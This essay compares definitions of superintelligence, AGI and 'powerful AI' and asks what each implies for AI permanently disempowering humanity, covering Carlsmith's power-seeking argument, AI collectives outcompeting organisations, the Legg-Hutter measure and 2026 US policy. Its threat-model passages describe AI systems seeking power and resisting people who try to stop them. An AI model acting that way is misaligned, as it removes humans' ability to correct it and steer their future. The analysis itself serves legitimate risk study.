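# How superintelligence, AGI and powerful AI differ, and what each means for human disempowerment

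## What a capability threshold is

Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day permanently take control of the future away from humans. There are three main answers to how capable AI would have to be to do that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's answer is superintelligence, an intellect far better than humans in virtually every field. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) sets a lower threshold, AI that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. The third answer is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as able as a person across a wide range of tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) notes that some people treat AGI as the point where extreme risks begin.

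Superintelligence, AGI and powerful AI are each a capability threshold, a stated level of performance over a stated range of tasks, which an AI system either reaches or does not. These thresholds differ widely. A system that does chemistry better than any living chemist but is useless at law, cookery and conversation is far from superintelligence and is not AGI. Yet it could well meet Carlsmith's standard of performance, which can be called "powerful AI", though other people use the phrase differently. Whether such a system belongs in a discussion of humanity losing control depends on which threshold is meant.

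The worry about human disempowerment is older than all three terms. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that at some stage we should expect machines "to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Perhaps the first threshold in the strict sense came from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (reproduced in History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). He opened the paper with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, set the threshold at an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Most people now use the wording from his 2014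 book *Superintelligence*, which requires greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The introductory site AISafety.info ranks this as by far the highest bar among the terms it compares. Carlsmith, in 2021, set a weaker threshold. He wanted to pick out systems whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously, and he did not think they had to be superintelligent, or AGI, or "human-level" in any of the usual senses.

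### Four choices

Anyone who states a capability threshold has to specify which domains count, how well the system must perform in them, which humans it must match or beat, and whether the threshold applies to one system or to many working together. People often specify one or two of these and leave the rest unstated.

The three thresholds differ most visibly in the domains they cover. Superintelligence covers virtually all of them. Morris and colleagues' definition of AGI covers most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but excludes physical ones, so a system without a body can qualify. Carlsmith requires only some set of tasks that grant significant power "in today's world", and he admits that the set can shift dramatically as technology and society change. Skill at hacking computers, for example, would have been useless in 1900. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein,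 Franklin and colleagues, 2026) considers the widest range of tasks. It draws on the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Nobody could run that test in full, but it makes intelligence a continuum, so Genewein and colleagues see no need to fix exactly where AGI stops and superintelligence starts.

A threshold also sets a level of performance. Matching humans, beating them and greatly exceeding them are separate demands, though "human-level or better" covers all three. Morris and colleagues define levels by percentiles of skilled adults: a "Competent" system performs at or above the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A system must reach a level on most tasks to earn that rating, so a Competent AGI may be superhuman at several things.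 Carlsmith requires only that a system outperform the best humans, by any margin. He also warns against sliding from "better than human" to "arbitrarily capable", since a system could be dangerous at many points in between.

"Human level" means little unless we specify which humans. A system that drafts contracts better than 70% of adults may still be worse than every practising lawyer, because most adults have never drafted a contract. Morris and colleagues therefore compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, they would use people who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, prefer a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, though they concede that no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human ability. *Definitional alignment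 before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, argues that the decisive weakness of "better than humans" definitions is that they leave "human" unspecified, so a claim that a system has met them depends on quietly choosing a favourable group.

Individuals may be the wrong comparison. Carlsmith points out that a system could outperform the best individual workers by a significant margin and still lose to the best human organisations equipped with the best technology, including AI that works for them. Organisations seem more relevant to whether AI could take power from humanity, because humans would presumably resist as states and companies. Genewein and colleagues also use organised groups in their definition of superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with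 the technology of 2010. They fix a date because better tools make humans more capable. Without some cut-off, humans could match a superintelligence at anything by first building one and then giving it the problem.

Some definitions count a group of AI systems as a single system. Carlsmith's "system" can consist of many smaller systems interacting, provided that together they automate the task more or less fully. For Genewein and colleagues, a single superintelligence may be a collective of millions of running copies. In 1998 Bostrom likewise allowed an ensemble of networked computers, but he ruled out companies and the scientific community. He wrote that they can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. It is also unclear where one system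 ends. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a model together with the tools and software around it. They accept the awkward consequence that the model's measured intelligence then depends on that software, as if a calculator made a person more intelligent. The same model might fall short of a threshold on its own but cross it when connected to a laboratory and ten thousand copies of itself.

### Performance and generality

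A system's level of performance and the range of domains it covers vary independently. Morris and colleagues call the first performance, or depth, and the second generality, or breadth. A pocket calculator does long division faster and more reliably than any human, but it can do little besides arithmetic, and improving its long division would not widen that range. An early chatbot, such as the first version of ChatGPT, would attempt almost anything a user could put into words, from a sonnet to a tax question, but did much of it badly. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, draws the same contrast between calculators, which are "superhuman but narrow", and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

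On the scale of Morris and colleagues, ChatGPT in September 2023 was "Emerging", or equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human at most tasks, but it was already "Competent" at short essays and simple programming. They do not count calculator software as AI. They class AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and the chess engine Stockfish as superhuman but narrow. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces their scheme with changes.

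However, classifying systems as either "narrow" or "general" is too coarse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels of generality, the highest being a system that can carry out the full range of human cognitive tasks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues treat generality as all-or-nothing when it comes in degrees. The degrees matter particularly for Carlsmith's threshold, because a system that excels at hacking, military strategy and persuasion, but little else, is broader than a chess engine and narrower than a person.

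The thresholds differ in generality and performance. Superintelligence is high on both. AGI is high on generality but, on the usual definitions, only moderate on performance. Powerful AI is high on performance in certain fields and may or may not be general. Because there are two dimensions, powerful AI is not simply "more advanced" or "less advanced" than AGI. Actual systems have what *A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls a "jagged" profile, strong in some areas and weak in others. People often blur these distinctions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence.

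### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Fuel is necessary for driving a petrol car but not sufficient, because the battery may be flat. Falling into a lake is sufficient for getting wet but not necessary, since you can also get wet in the rain.

A capability threshold is necessary for disempowerment by AI if disempowerment cannot happen below it. It is sufficient if crossing it makes disempowerment possible, even if not certain. People often confuse the two. If a superintelligence could take over the world, then superintelligence is sufficient, but it does not follow that there is nothing to fear until superintelligence arrives. That would be true only if superintelligence were also necessary.

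The two aims also require different thresholds. Being confident that nothing below the threshold is dangerous requires a low one, which some harmless systems will cross, while being confident that everything above it is dangerous requires a high one, which some dangerous systems may not reach. Carlsmith knowingly chose a low threshold. He grants that his condition includes systems that might not be very threatening, even in aggregate, and says he has yet to hear of a good threshold that is both necessary and sufficient and is "skeptical that one exists".

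He does not give the reason there, but a later part of his report suggests one. Whether a system gains power depends on both its ability and the strength of the opposition, which changes over time. Hacking skill that would have overwhelmed the computer security of 2021 might achieve little against later defences, especially if other AI systems help to run them. No fixed level of skill could then mark the boundary in every case. He also allows that systems that don't meet his own definition might seek power.

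### Disempowerment, extinction and accidents

The fifth of the six premises in Carlsmith's argument is that power-seeking by AI systems will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. By power he means the kind of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives, which would include money, computing resources and political influence. Disempowerment in this sense means that nearly everyone permanently loses the ability to steer their own future.

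Many AI systems of similar strength could disempower humans while competing among themselves, even if no single system ruled the world. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees today. No one human or human institution controls the planet, and humans compete with each other all the time, but chimpanzees have no say in the result.

He is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems impose after humans have lost control of them. This excludes deliberately sharing power with AI systems in full knowledge of what that involves, which he thinks may ultimately be the right path. It also excludes a dictator ruling everyone else through obedient AI, which would be terrible but would leave a human in control of the machines.

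Extinction would disempower everybody, but humans could also be disempowered and survive, as chimpanzees have. Carlsmith notes that an AI system might gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as supplying valuable goods and services. Humans could then live on, perhaps in some comfort, without deciding anything important. An argument that AI is unlikely to kill every human therefore does not refute the claim that it could disempower them.

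Ordinary accidents, such as plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns, also differ in that the damage they cause is passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not resist the clean-up. An AI system that sought power would work against the people trying to stop it, and Carlsmith thinks this could make a failure permanent. If a system does not resist, he finds it much harder to see why humans would fail to notice the problem and correct it in time. Humanity might still recover from very large damage, including the more than a trillion dollars' worth that AI systems cause by seeking power in his fourth premise. He also separates disempowerment, the subject of his fifth premise, from existential catastrophe, the subject of his sixth, which is a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to civilisation. Someone who expected AI systems to make good use of the world could accept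 the fifth premise and reject the sixth.

### Ability, inclination and permission

A capability threshold describes what a system can do, which doesn't show what it will tend to do, just as a locksmith's ability to burgle houses doesn't show that he wants to. Burnell and colleagues call these tendencies "propensities", such as how willing a system is to take risks, and measure them separately from ability. Carlsmith also separates the two, and distinguishes between outperforming humans at hacking, making plans in pursuit of objectives, and understanding what power over humans would bring. A system could have all three properties and still have harmless objectives.

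Morris and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI should concern a system's potential rather than its deployment. By this standard, a system that can do the work qualifies even if the law or its owner keeps it from doing any. A system may therefore have crossed a threshold even if it is switched off in a laboratory.

Capability and access are not fully separate, because what a system has access to affects which capabilities it can gain. Carlsmith observes that gaining new capabilities can take computing resources, data and a good deal of trial and error, some of it in the physical world. A system without these may stay below a threshold that an identical copy with access to a data centre would later cross.

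## What counts as superintelligence

In 2014, Bostrom defined superintelligence as "any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all ...". He called the definition tentative, and each phrase leaves something unspecified.

"Any intellect" leaves open what the intellect is made of. When Bostrom first defined superintelligence, in 1998, he allowed for anything from a digital computer to brain tissue grown in a laboratory, and he did not require it to be conscious. The definition concerns only how well the intellect performs, so someone who thinks computers can never have experiences can still believe that superintelligence is possible.

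"Greatly exceeds" doesn't specify a margin. Chess ratings show how far one player is ahead of another, but nothing similar exists for wisdom or social skill. The phrase is also a problem for tasks that humans already do about as well as possible. Two careful players of noughts and crosses always draw, so no superintelligence could greatly exceed a bright ten-year-old at that game, or at guessing fair coin tosses. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They define superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every sort of prediction and steering problem, where "steering" means choosing actions that bring about some outcome. They exclude problems that leave little room for improvement on human performance.

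"Humans" could mean typical humans or the best ones. The 1998 definition specifies "the best human brains", and a later chapter of the 2014 book also compares superintelligence with the best current human minds. In a piece for the website Edge, Bostrom again used the best human brains as the standard but required superiority in "every significant cognitive domain", exempting only trivial ones.

"Virtually all domains of interest" allows exceptions but doesn't limit how important they can be. Bostrom's 1998 definition required scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, but the 2014 wording names no specific fields. Whether an AI qualifies also depends on how we divide up fields, since chemistry could be one domain or fifty. An AI that beat everyone at everything except persuasion would probably meet the definition, yet persuasion may be one of the skills an AI would most need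 to gain power.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

*Superintelligence 5*, a guide written for an online reading group, summarises three forms that Bostrom's book says a superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster than humans at ordinary tasks.

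Computer hardware could allow an artificial mind to think much faster than a human. Carlsmith notes that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern computer's clock can tick about two billion times a second, roughly ten million times as fast. An artificial mind would not necessarily think ten million times faster, since a single thought might take many more ticks than neuron firings. But a mind that ran ten thousand times faster than a human one would fit a year of thought into about 53 minutes, and waiting ten minutes for a laboratory result would be like waiting more than two months. Its advantage would be greatest in fields such as mathematics, where there is little to wait for, and smallest where progress depends on slow experiments.

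A collective does best on work that splits into parts. A thousand translators can finish an encyclopedia far sooner than one can, but extra people do little to speed up a proof in which each step depends on the one before. In the reading-group guide's example, one person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one person at normal speed. Members of a group also spend time talking to each other. The guide therefore suggests that a speed superintelligence could do anything a comparable collective one could, at least as well, except perhaps where the group's members know different things.

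Commenters on the guide disagreed about how much extra minds help. One said there may be a thousand times as many trained composers now as in Mozart's time, but there are not a thousand Mozarts. From his unpublished lists of major advances, he estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science is organised, saying that scientists cannot read most of what other scientists write. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, a one-atom-thick form of carbon, said each of his experiments had been much more complicated than the last.

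If poor communication holds science back, a million copies of an AI researcher might avoid this problem because, as Genewein and colleagues note, identical copies could share what they learn directly and at high speed. But if the easy discoveries have already been made, the copies would face harder problems just as humans do.

Quality is the hardest form to measure. The usual comparison is with other animals: no number of chimpanzees, given any amount of time, would prove a theorem, and a quality superintelligence might have abilities that are similarly out of reach for us. But as the guide points out, it is unclear what it would mean for a mind to be ten times better in quality, whereas "ten times faster" is easy to understand.

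Bostrom distinguishes between what each form of superintelligence can do by itself, its "direct reach", and what it can do by first creating something else, its "indirect reach". The forms differ in direct reach, so a speed superintelligence might be unable to solve a problem that requires a kind of insight it lacks. But it could spend the equivalent of thousands of years designing a quality superintelligence that could solve it. Bostrom thinks all the forms have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others.

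A threshold for superintelligence has to measure direct reach, meaning what a system can do itself, because humanity's indirect reach already includes everything that any superintelligence we could build would do. Genewein and colleagues close this loophole with their 2010 cut-off. Time limits also matter, because a speed superintelligence with ordinary human insight would do no better than a person on an untimed test but far better on a one-hour test.

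### Better than any human, or better than all of them

Bostrom (1998) and Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) compare superintelligence with individual people. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is less clear. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which could mean outperforming each person individually or all people working together.

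The letter demands a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. A March 2026 draft bill from the Office of Sen. Sanders (2026) quotes this demand and names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among its supporters. The ban would apply to weaker systems if superintelligence is defined by comparison with individual people rather than with humanity as a whole.

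Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years, and say it should finish the same work in one year or less. Ten thousand experts would do 100,000 years of work in a decade, so an AI that thought exactly as an expert does would have to do that much in one year, if the experts wasted no effort. Real organisations waste a great deal of effort, so the true requirement would be lower, but an AI could be more capable than any living expert and still fall far short of it.

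They also considered an even higher bar, under which adding a large group of humans to a system would make practically no difference to what it could achieve. They decided against it, partly because people might conclude that humans had become obsolete, even though getting anything humans find worthwhile out of the system would still require humans. They accept, however, that a system that only matched experts, but did so across a broad range of tasks, would arguably be a form of superintelligence, since no person is an expert in law, surgery and particle physics at once.

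An AI that tried to take power would probably face organisations rather than lone individuals, but Carlsmith points out that AI agents could form groups too. Human organisations are limited by their members' abilities in ways that a company staffed entirely by AI would not be. An AI that was better than any individual, and could run as many copies as an organisation has people, might therefore soon outperform the organisation too.

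Some writers on AI risk have proposed the term "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that is overwhelmingly smarter than humanity as a whole. They would let "superintelligence" cover weaker systems, since people increasingly use it that way, sometimes for AI that is merely very good at certain programming tasks. Critics object that the new term doesn't describe the AI alone, because whether an AI overwhelms humanity also depends on human defences. They also want to distinguish AI that nobody could control from weaker AI that could build it, because the two require different precautions. For example, denying the weaker AI large amounts of computing power might stop it from building the stronger one.

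How much support an argument about disempowerment needs depends on whether superintelligence is defined by comparison with individuals or with all of humanity. If a superintelligence can by definition outthink all of humanity working together, its ability to disempower humans is hardly surprising, and most of the dispute is about whether anyone could build it. Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence could take over the world needs much more support if it can only outthink each person separately.

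### The Legg-Hutter measure

The Legg-Hutter score, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, avoids the problem of how to divide up domains, because it covers every computable task. The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent, π, is a rule for choosing an action based on everything observed so far. The symbol μ stands for an environment, such as a game, together with the rewards it gives. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The environment's complexity, K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that generates it. Its weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. Multiplying the expected reward by the weight for every environment and adding up the results (Σ) gives Υ(π), the agent's intelligence.

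Suppose only two environments exist. One is a simple game with a complexity of 2 bits and so a weight of 0.25. The other is a negotiation with a complexity of 12 bits and so a weight of about 0.00024. (A real negotiation would need a vastly longer program.) Anna earns 0.9 in the game and 0.1 in the negotiation, so her score is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.00024 × 0.1, or about 0.225. Ben earns 0.7 in the game and a perfect 1.0 in the negotiation, so his score is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.00024 × 1.0, or about 0.175. Anna therefore counts as more intelligent, even though Ben scores ten times as high in the negotiation.

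If we add 99 more environments, each as complex as the negotiation, and Anna earns 0.1 and Ben 1.0 in every one, then Ben is far better in 100 of the 101 environments, which must count as virtually all. But his score rises only to about 0.199, while Anna's rises to about 0.227 and is still higher because the simple game has so much weight.

A high average therefore doesn't guarantee superiority in virtually every domain, or the reverse. If Ben were also better at the simple game, his score would have to be higher, but "virtually all" allows an exception, and that exception may carry most of the weight in the average. The measure gives especially little weight to the tasks that matter most for disempowerment. Simulating a parliament and the people trying to persuade it would take an enormous program, so skill at persuading parliaments would add almost nothing to an agent's score.

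The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Switching languages changes any environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which often makes little difference in theory. But if the simple game took 12 bits in another language and nothing else changed, Ben would win even the original contest.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for AI that has to work in ours. They suggest the measure could include only tasks of current or future human interest, or give those tasks extra weight. Leaving out the other tasks would bring the measure closer to Bostrom's definition, but would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees that make it attractive. They use the score as a formal basis for the idea that intelligence is a matter of doing well over wider and wider classes of tasks, not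 as a literal measurement.

### Universal AI

Hutter described an agent called AIXI that reaches the maximum of this measure, and Genewein and colleagues treat this "universal AI" as the theoretical limit of superintelligence. AIXI begins by considering every computable environment as a possible description of its world, and gives simpler ones a higher probability. After each observation, it lowers the probability of the environments that made the observation unlikely. It then chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward across all the remaining possibilities. It explores when the information is likely to be worth more than the reward it gives up to get it, and stops once it is sure enough of its surroundings.

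AIXI is uncomputable, meaning that no program can carry out its calculations exactly, however much time it has. Programs can approximate it more closely with more computing power, but the simplest approximations need rapidly growing resources for each small gain. AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable environments and is not computable itself. A 2025 extension of the theory addresses this by allowing an agent to reason about environments that contain it and others like it.

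AIXI achieves the highest average performance over all computable environments, but a more specialised system may beat it in a particular environment or on a particular set of tests. AIXI is also a method of learning, so a fair comparison with a trained AI system would have to give it the same data. Without any data, it would be worse at French than a French toddler. It therefore makes sense that Bostrom's definition allows exceptions, because one that required superiority over every specialist at every task might exclude even AIXI, the theoretical maximum.

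No superintelligence that people could build would be all-powerful. Genewein and colleagues list limits that no amount of intelligence removes, such as the speed of light, the energy that computation requires and the time it takes to build things. They add that we can infer little from these limits about particular feats. For example, nobody can work out from the laws of physics whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

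### Superintelligence in American law

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, sets a much lower threshold than Bostrom's. The bill covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Matching humans would be enough, and a broad range could be far narrower than the "virtually all domains" in Bostrom's definition. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as covering AI that "exceeds" human cognition, which makes the threshold sound higher than it is.

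The bill also counts as superintelligence any AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however narrow its abilities. This may be sensible in a law meant to prevent that danger whatever its source, but it means that AI short of superintelligence could never, by definition, disempower humanity.

President Donald Trump has applied the term "superintelligence" to all AI. He told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that he would use it because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake" (Roll Call). *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order he signed on 29 September, requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications wherever the law permits, according to the full text in Hindustan Times.

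The order gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* cover a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions, for objectives set by humans, that influence real or virtual environments. Email spam filters and programs that recommend films would qualify, because the definition does not require the system to outperform humans or reach any other level of capability. The order changes no statute and imposes no duties on private companies, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

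A narrower definition may follow, though only Congress can change the one in the statute. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to submit proposed wording for a law defining "Super Intelligence" in its own right. The wording has to reflect the capabilities the order attributes to "today's frontier systems", so it would probably set a threshold far below Bostrom's. The administration does not appear to have published a proposal by the deadline. Arnold & Porter point out that the order does not say whether the proposal will be public, so the adviser may still have submitted one. Around the time of the deadline, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026)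 reported the announcement without mentioning any new definition.

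## What counts as artificial general intelligence

Mark Gubrud coined the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military technology. He meant AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised the term among computer scientists from 2001, without the comparison to the brain. Morris and colleagues, who trace this history, think 100 AI experts would probably give 100 related but different definitions of the term.

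Most definitions concern either what a system can do, what it can learn to do, or what work it could take over from people.

### Doing, learning and working

Definitions of AGI differ in which people a machine must match. Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do "the cognitive tasks that people can typically do". *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, requires AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". *Keep the Future Human* (2023) separates "weak" AGI, which performs at about the level of an average human, from "full" AGI, which can do roughly all human intellectual work at or beyond expert level without help. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a definition that requires AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, which is close to superintelligence.

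Murray Shanahan defines AGI by its ability to learn, describing it as AI that is not specialised but "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests of reasoning, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of practice. Suppose two systems play bridge equally well, but one needed ten million practice games and the other needed only a rulebook and an afternoon. They would score the same on a test of bridge, but Chollet would rate the fast learner as far more intelligent. A system that could not yet do anything useful, but could learn any profession in a month, would meet Shanahan's definition long before it matched a well-educated adult.

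Carlsmith prefers to define "human-level AI" as machines that do nearly all work better and more cheaply than human workers. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work. The charter's bar is lower because it requires only "most" work and ignores cost. A system that could do any desk job better than people but cost $5,000 an hour to run might meet OpenAI's definition, and Legg and Goertzel's, but not Carlsmith's.

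Work also includes plumbing and nursing, which definitions based on cognitive tasks leave out. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical jobs, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. But a definition based on work may miss abilities that have no clear price, such as comforting a friend.

OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly used an even simpler economic test, whether an AI can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also earn billions. Profit also depends on the market, so a system could pass this test while it had no competitors and fail it after a rival cut prices, even if its abilities stayed the same.

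Small changes in wording matter even within one kind of definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites surveys in which AI experts gave a median date of 2047 for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Such machines would seem able to do every job, so the wording probably explains much of the 69-year gap.

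None of these definitions requires a machine to think the way people do. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, distinguish "human-level" intelligence, which performs as well as ours, from "human-like" intelligence, which works by similar processes, and a system could have either without the other. Morris and colleagues also leave consciousness out of their definition, because scientists have no agreed way to test a machine for it.

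### The levels of Morris and colleagues

In November 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine definitions of AGI and related ideas, then drew up a grid that could accommodate most of them. Its rows are levels of performance, from "No AI" and "Emerging" up to "Superhuman", and its two columns are "narrow" and "general". The general column requires the ability to learn new skills, so the grid considers both what a system can do and whether it can learn. The general entry in the "No AI" row is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service that passes small tasks to human workers.

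The grid shows how far apart definitions of AGI are. Morris and colleagues place Legg's and Shanahan's definitions at the Competent level, the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and OpenAI's at Virtuoso, the 99th. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who believed that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI, used the term for systems at the Emerging level. Two people could therefore agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

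Morris and colleagues did not build a test for their grid. They suggested that testers could rule out a level for a system by finding several tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. To show that it had reached the level, the system would have to pass most of a large and varied set of tasks, which testers would keep adding to. They did not specify which tasks to include or what share a system must pass, though they expected the share to be very high but below 100%. A system that passed 920 out of 1,000 tasks would qualify if the required share were 90% but not if it were 95%. If testers added 600 easy tasks and the system passed them all, its score would rise to 95% and it would qualify under either threshold.

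The rating can also depend on who is using the system. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people. But many users struggled to write the instructions that produced its best images, so in practice it might have been only Competent.

The grid has only two columns, which leaves it open to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that it treats generality as all or nothing. An AI that did the work of doctors, lawyers and accountants but nothing else would have to go in the same column as a chess engine. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use five levels of generality, which would separate the two. They also grade AI agents on autonomy, ability to affect their surroundings, and complexity of goals, since a system could be very general and still act only when a person tells it to.

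### The score of Hendrycks and colleagues

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a numerical measure of general intelligence. They started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed over a century by giving people many different tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together. For example, if people who are good at remembering stories also tend to be good at remembering lists, the two tests may draw on one underlying ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without using this work.

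Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory and weighted each at 10%, with a total of 100% meaning AGI. They divided each ability into smaller ones. Mathematics, for instance, consists of arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, each worth 2%. They then scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
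|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
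| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a recorded talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out a passage in 60 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, with most of the gain in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Neither model could store new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because a user has to explain everything again in each new conversation.

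The total can hide such a gap. A system with perfect scores for nine abilities and no long-term memory storage would get 90%, and so would a system that scored 90% on every ability. The system without memory storage would do badly in any job that takes longer than a day to learn. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether we can call a system generally intelligent if it cannot retain new information. He notes that a system that scored 90% for speed and nothing for memory storage would still get nine points towards AGI.

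Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead and recommend publishing all ten scores with it. They also accept that other weights could be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to about 44%.

"A Definition of AGI" compares a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. If that is right, multiplying the ten scores would make more sense than adding them. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 each score zero on at least one ability, so both would get an overall score of zero, and the measure would show no progress between 2023 and 2025. A single score can't show both steady improvement and the lack of an essential ability.

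Another difficulty is whether to count workarounds. A model with no lasting memory can reread a long record of earlier conversations, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues think these tricks give an illusion of generality, because rereading takes a lot of computation and breaks down on work that builds on weeks of experience. Morris and colleagues hold that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. On that view, a workaround that worked as well as memory would count just as much. The two positions may be closer than they seem, because a system whose workaround fails after a few weeks would do poorly on any test that lasted that long.

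The score also compares AI with an unusually able person. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every area, so many well-educated adults would probably fall short of it. Burnell and colleagues complain that existing tests of progress towards AGI lack robust comparisons with human performance.

### Has AGI arrived?

Agüera y Arcas, of Google, and Norvig, of Stanford University, said in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived. They argued that generality matters most, and that language models had it because they could discuss almost any topic, work in several languages and pick up new tasks from a few examples. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains access to a much broader range of abilities. Human minds don't work this way, since people who lose their speech through brain damage can still play chess or compose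 music. But he says language models have no clean division between language and reasoning.

Morris and colleagues replied that a system must also be good at the tasks it attempts. A model that will try any mathematics problem but often gets the answer wrong is general without being good enough to count as AGI.

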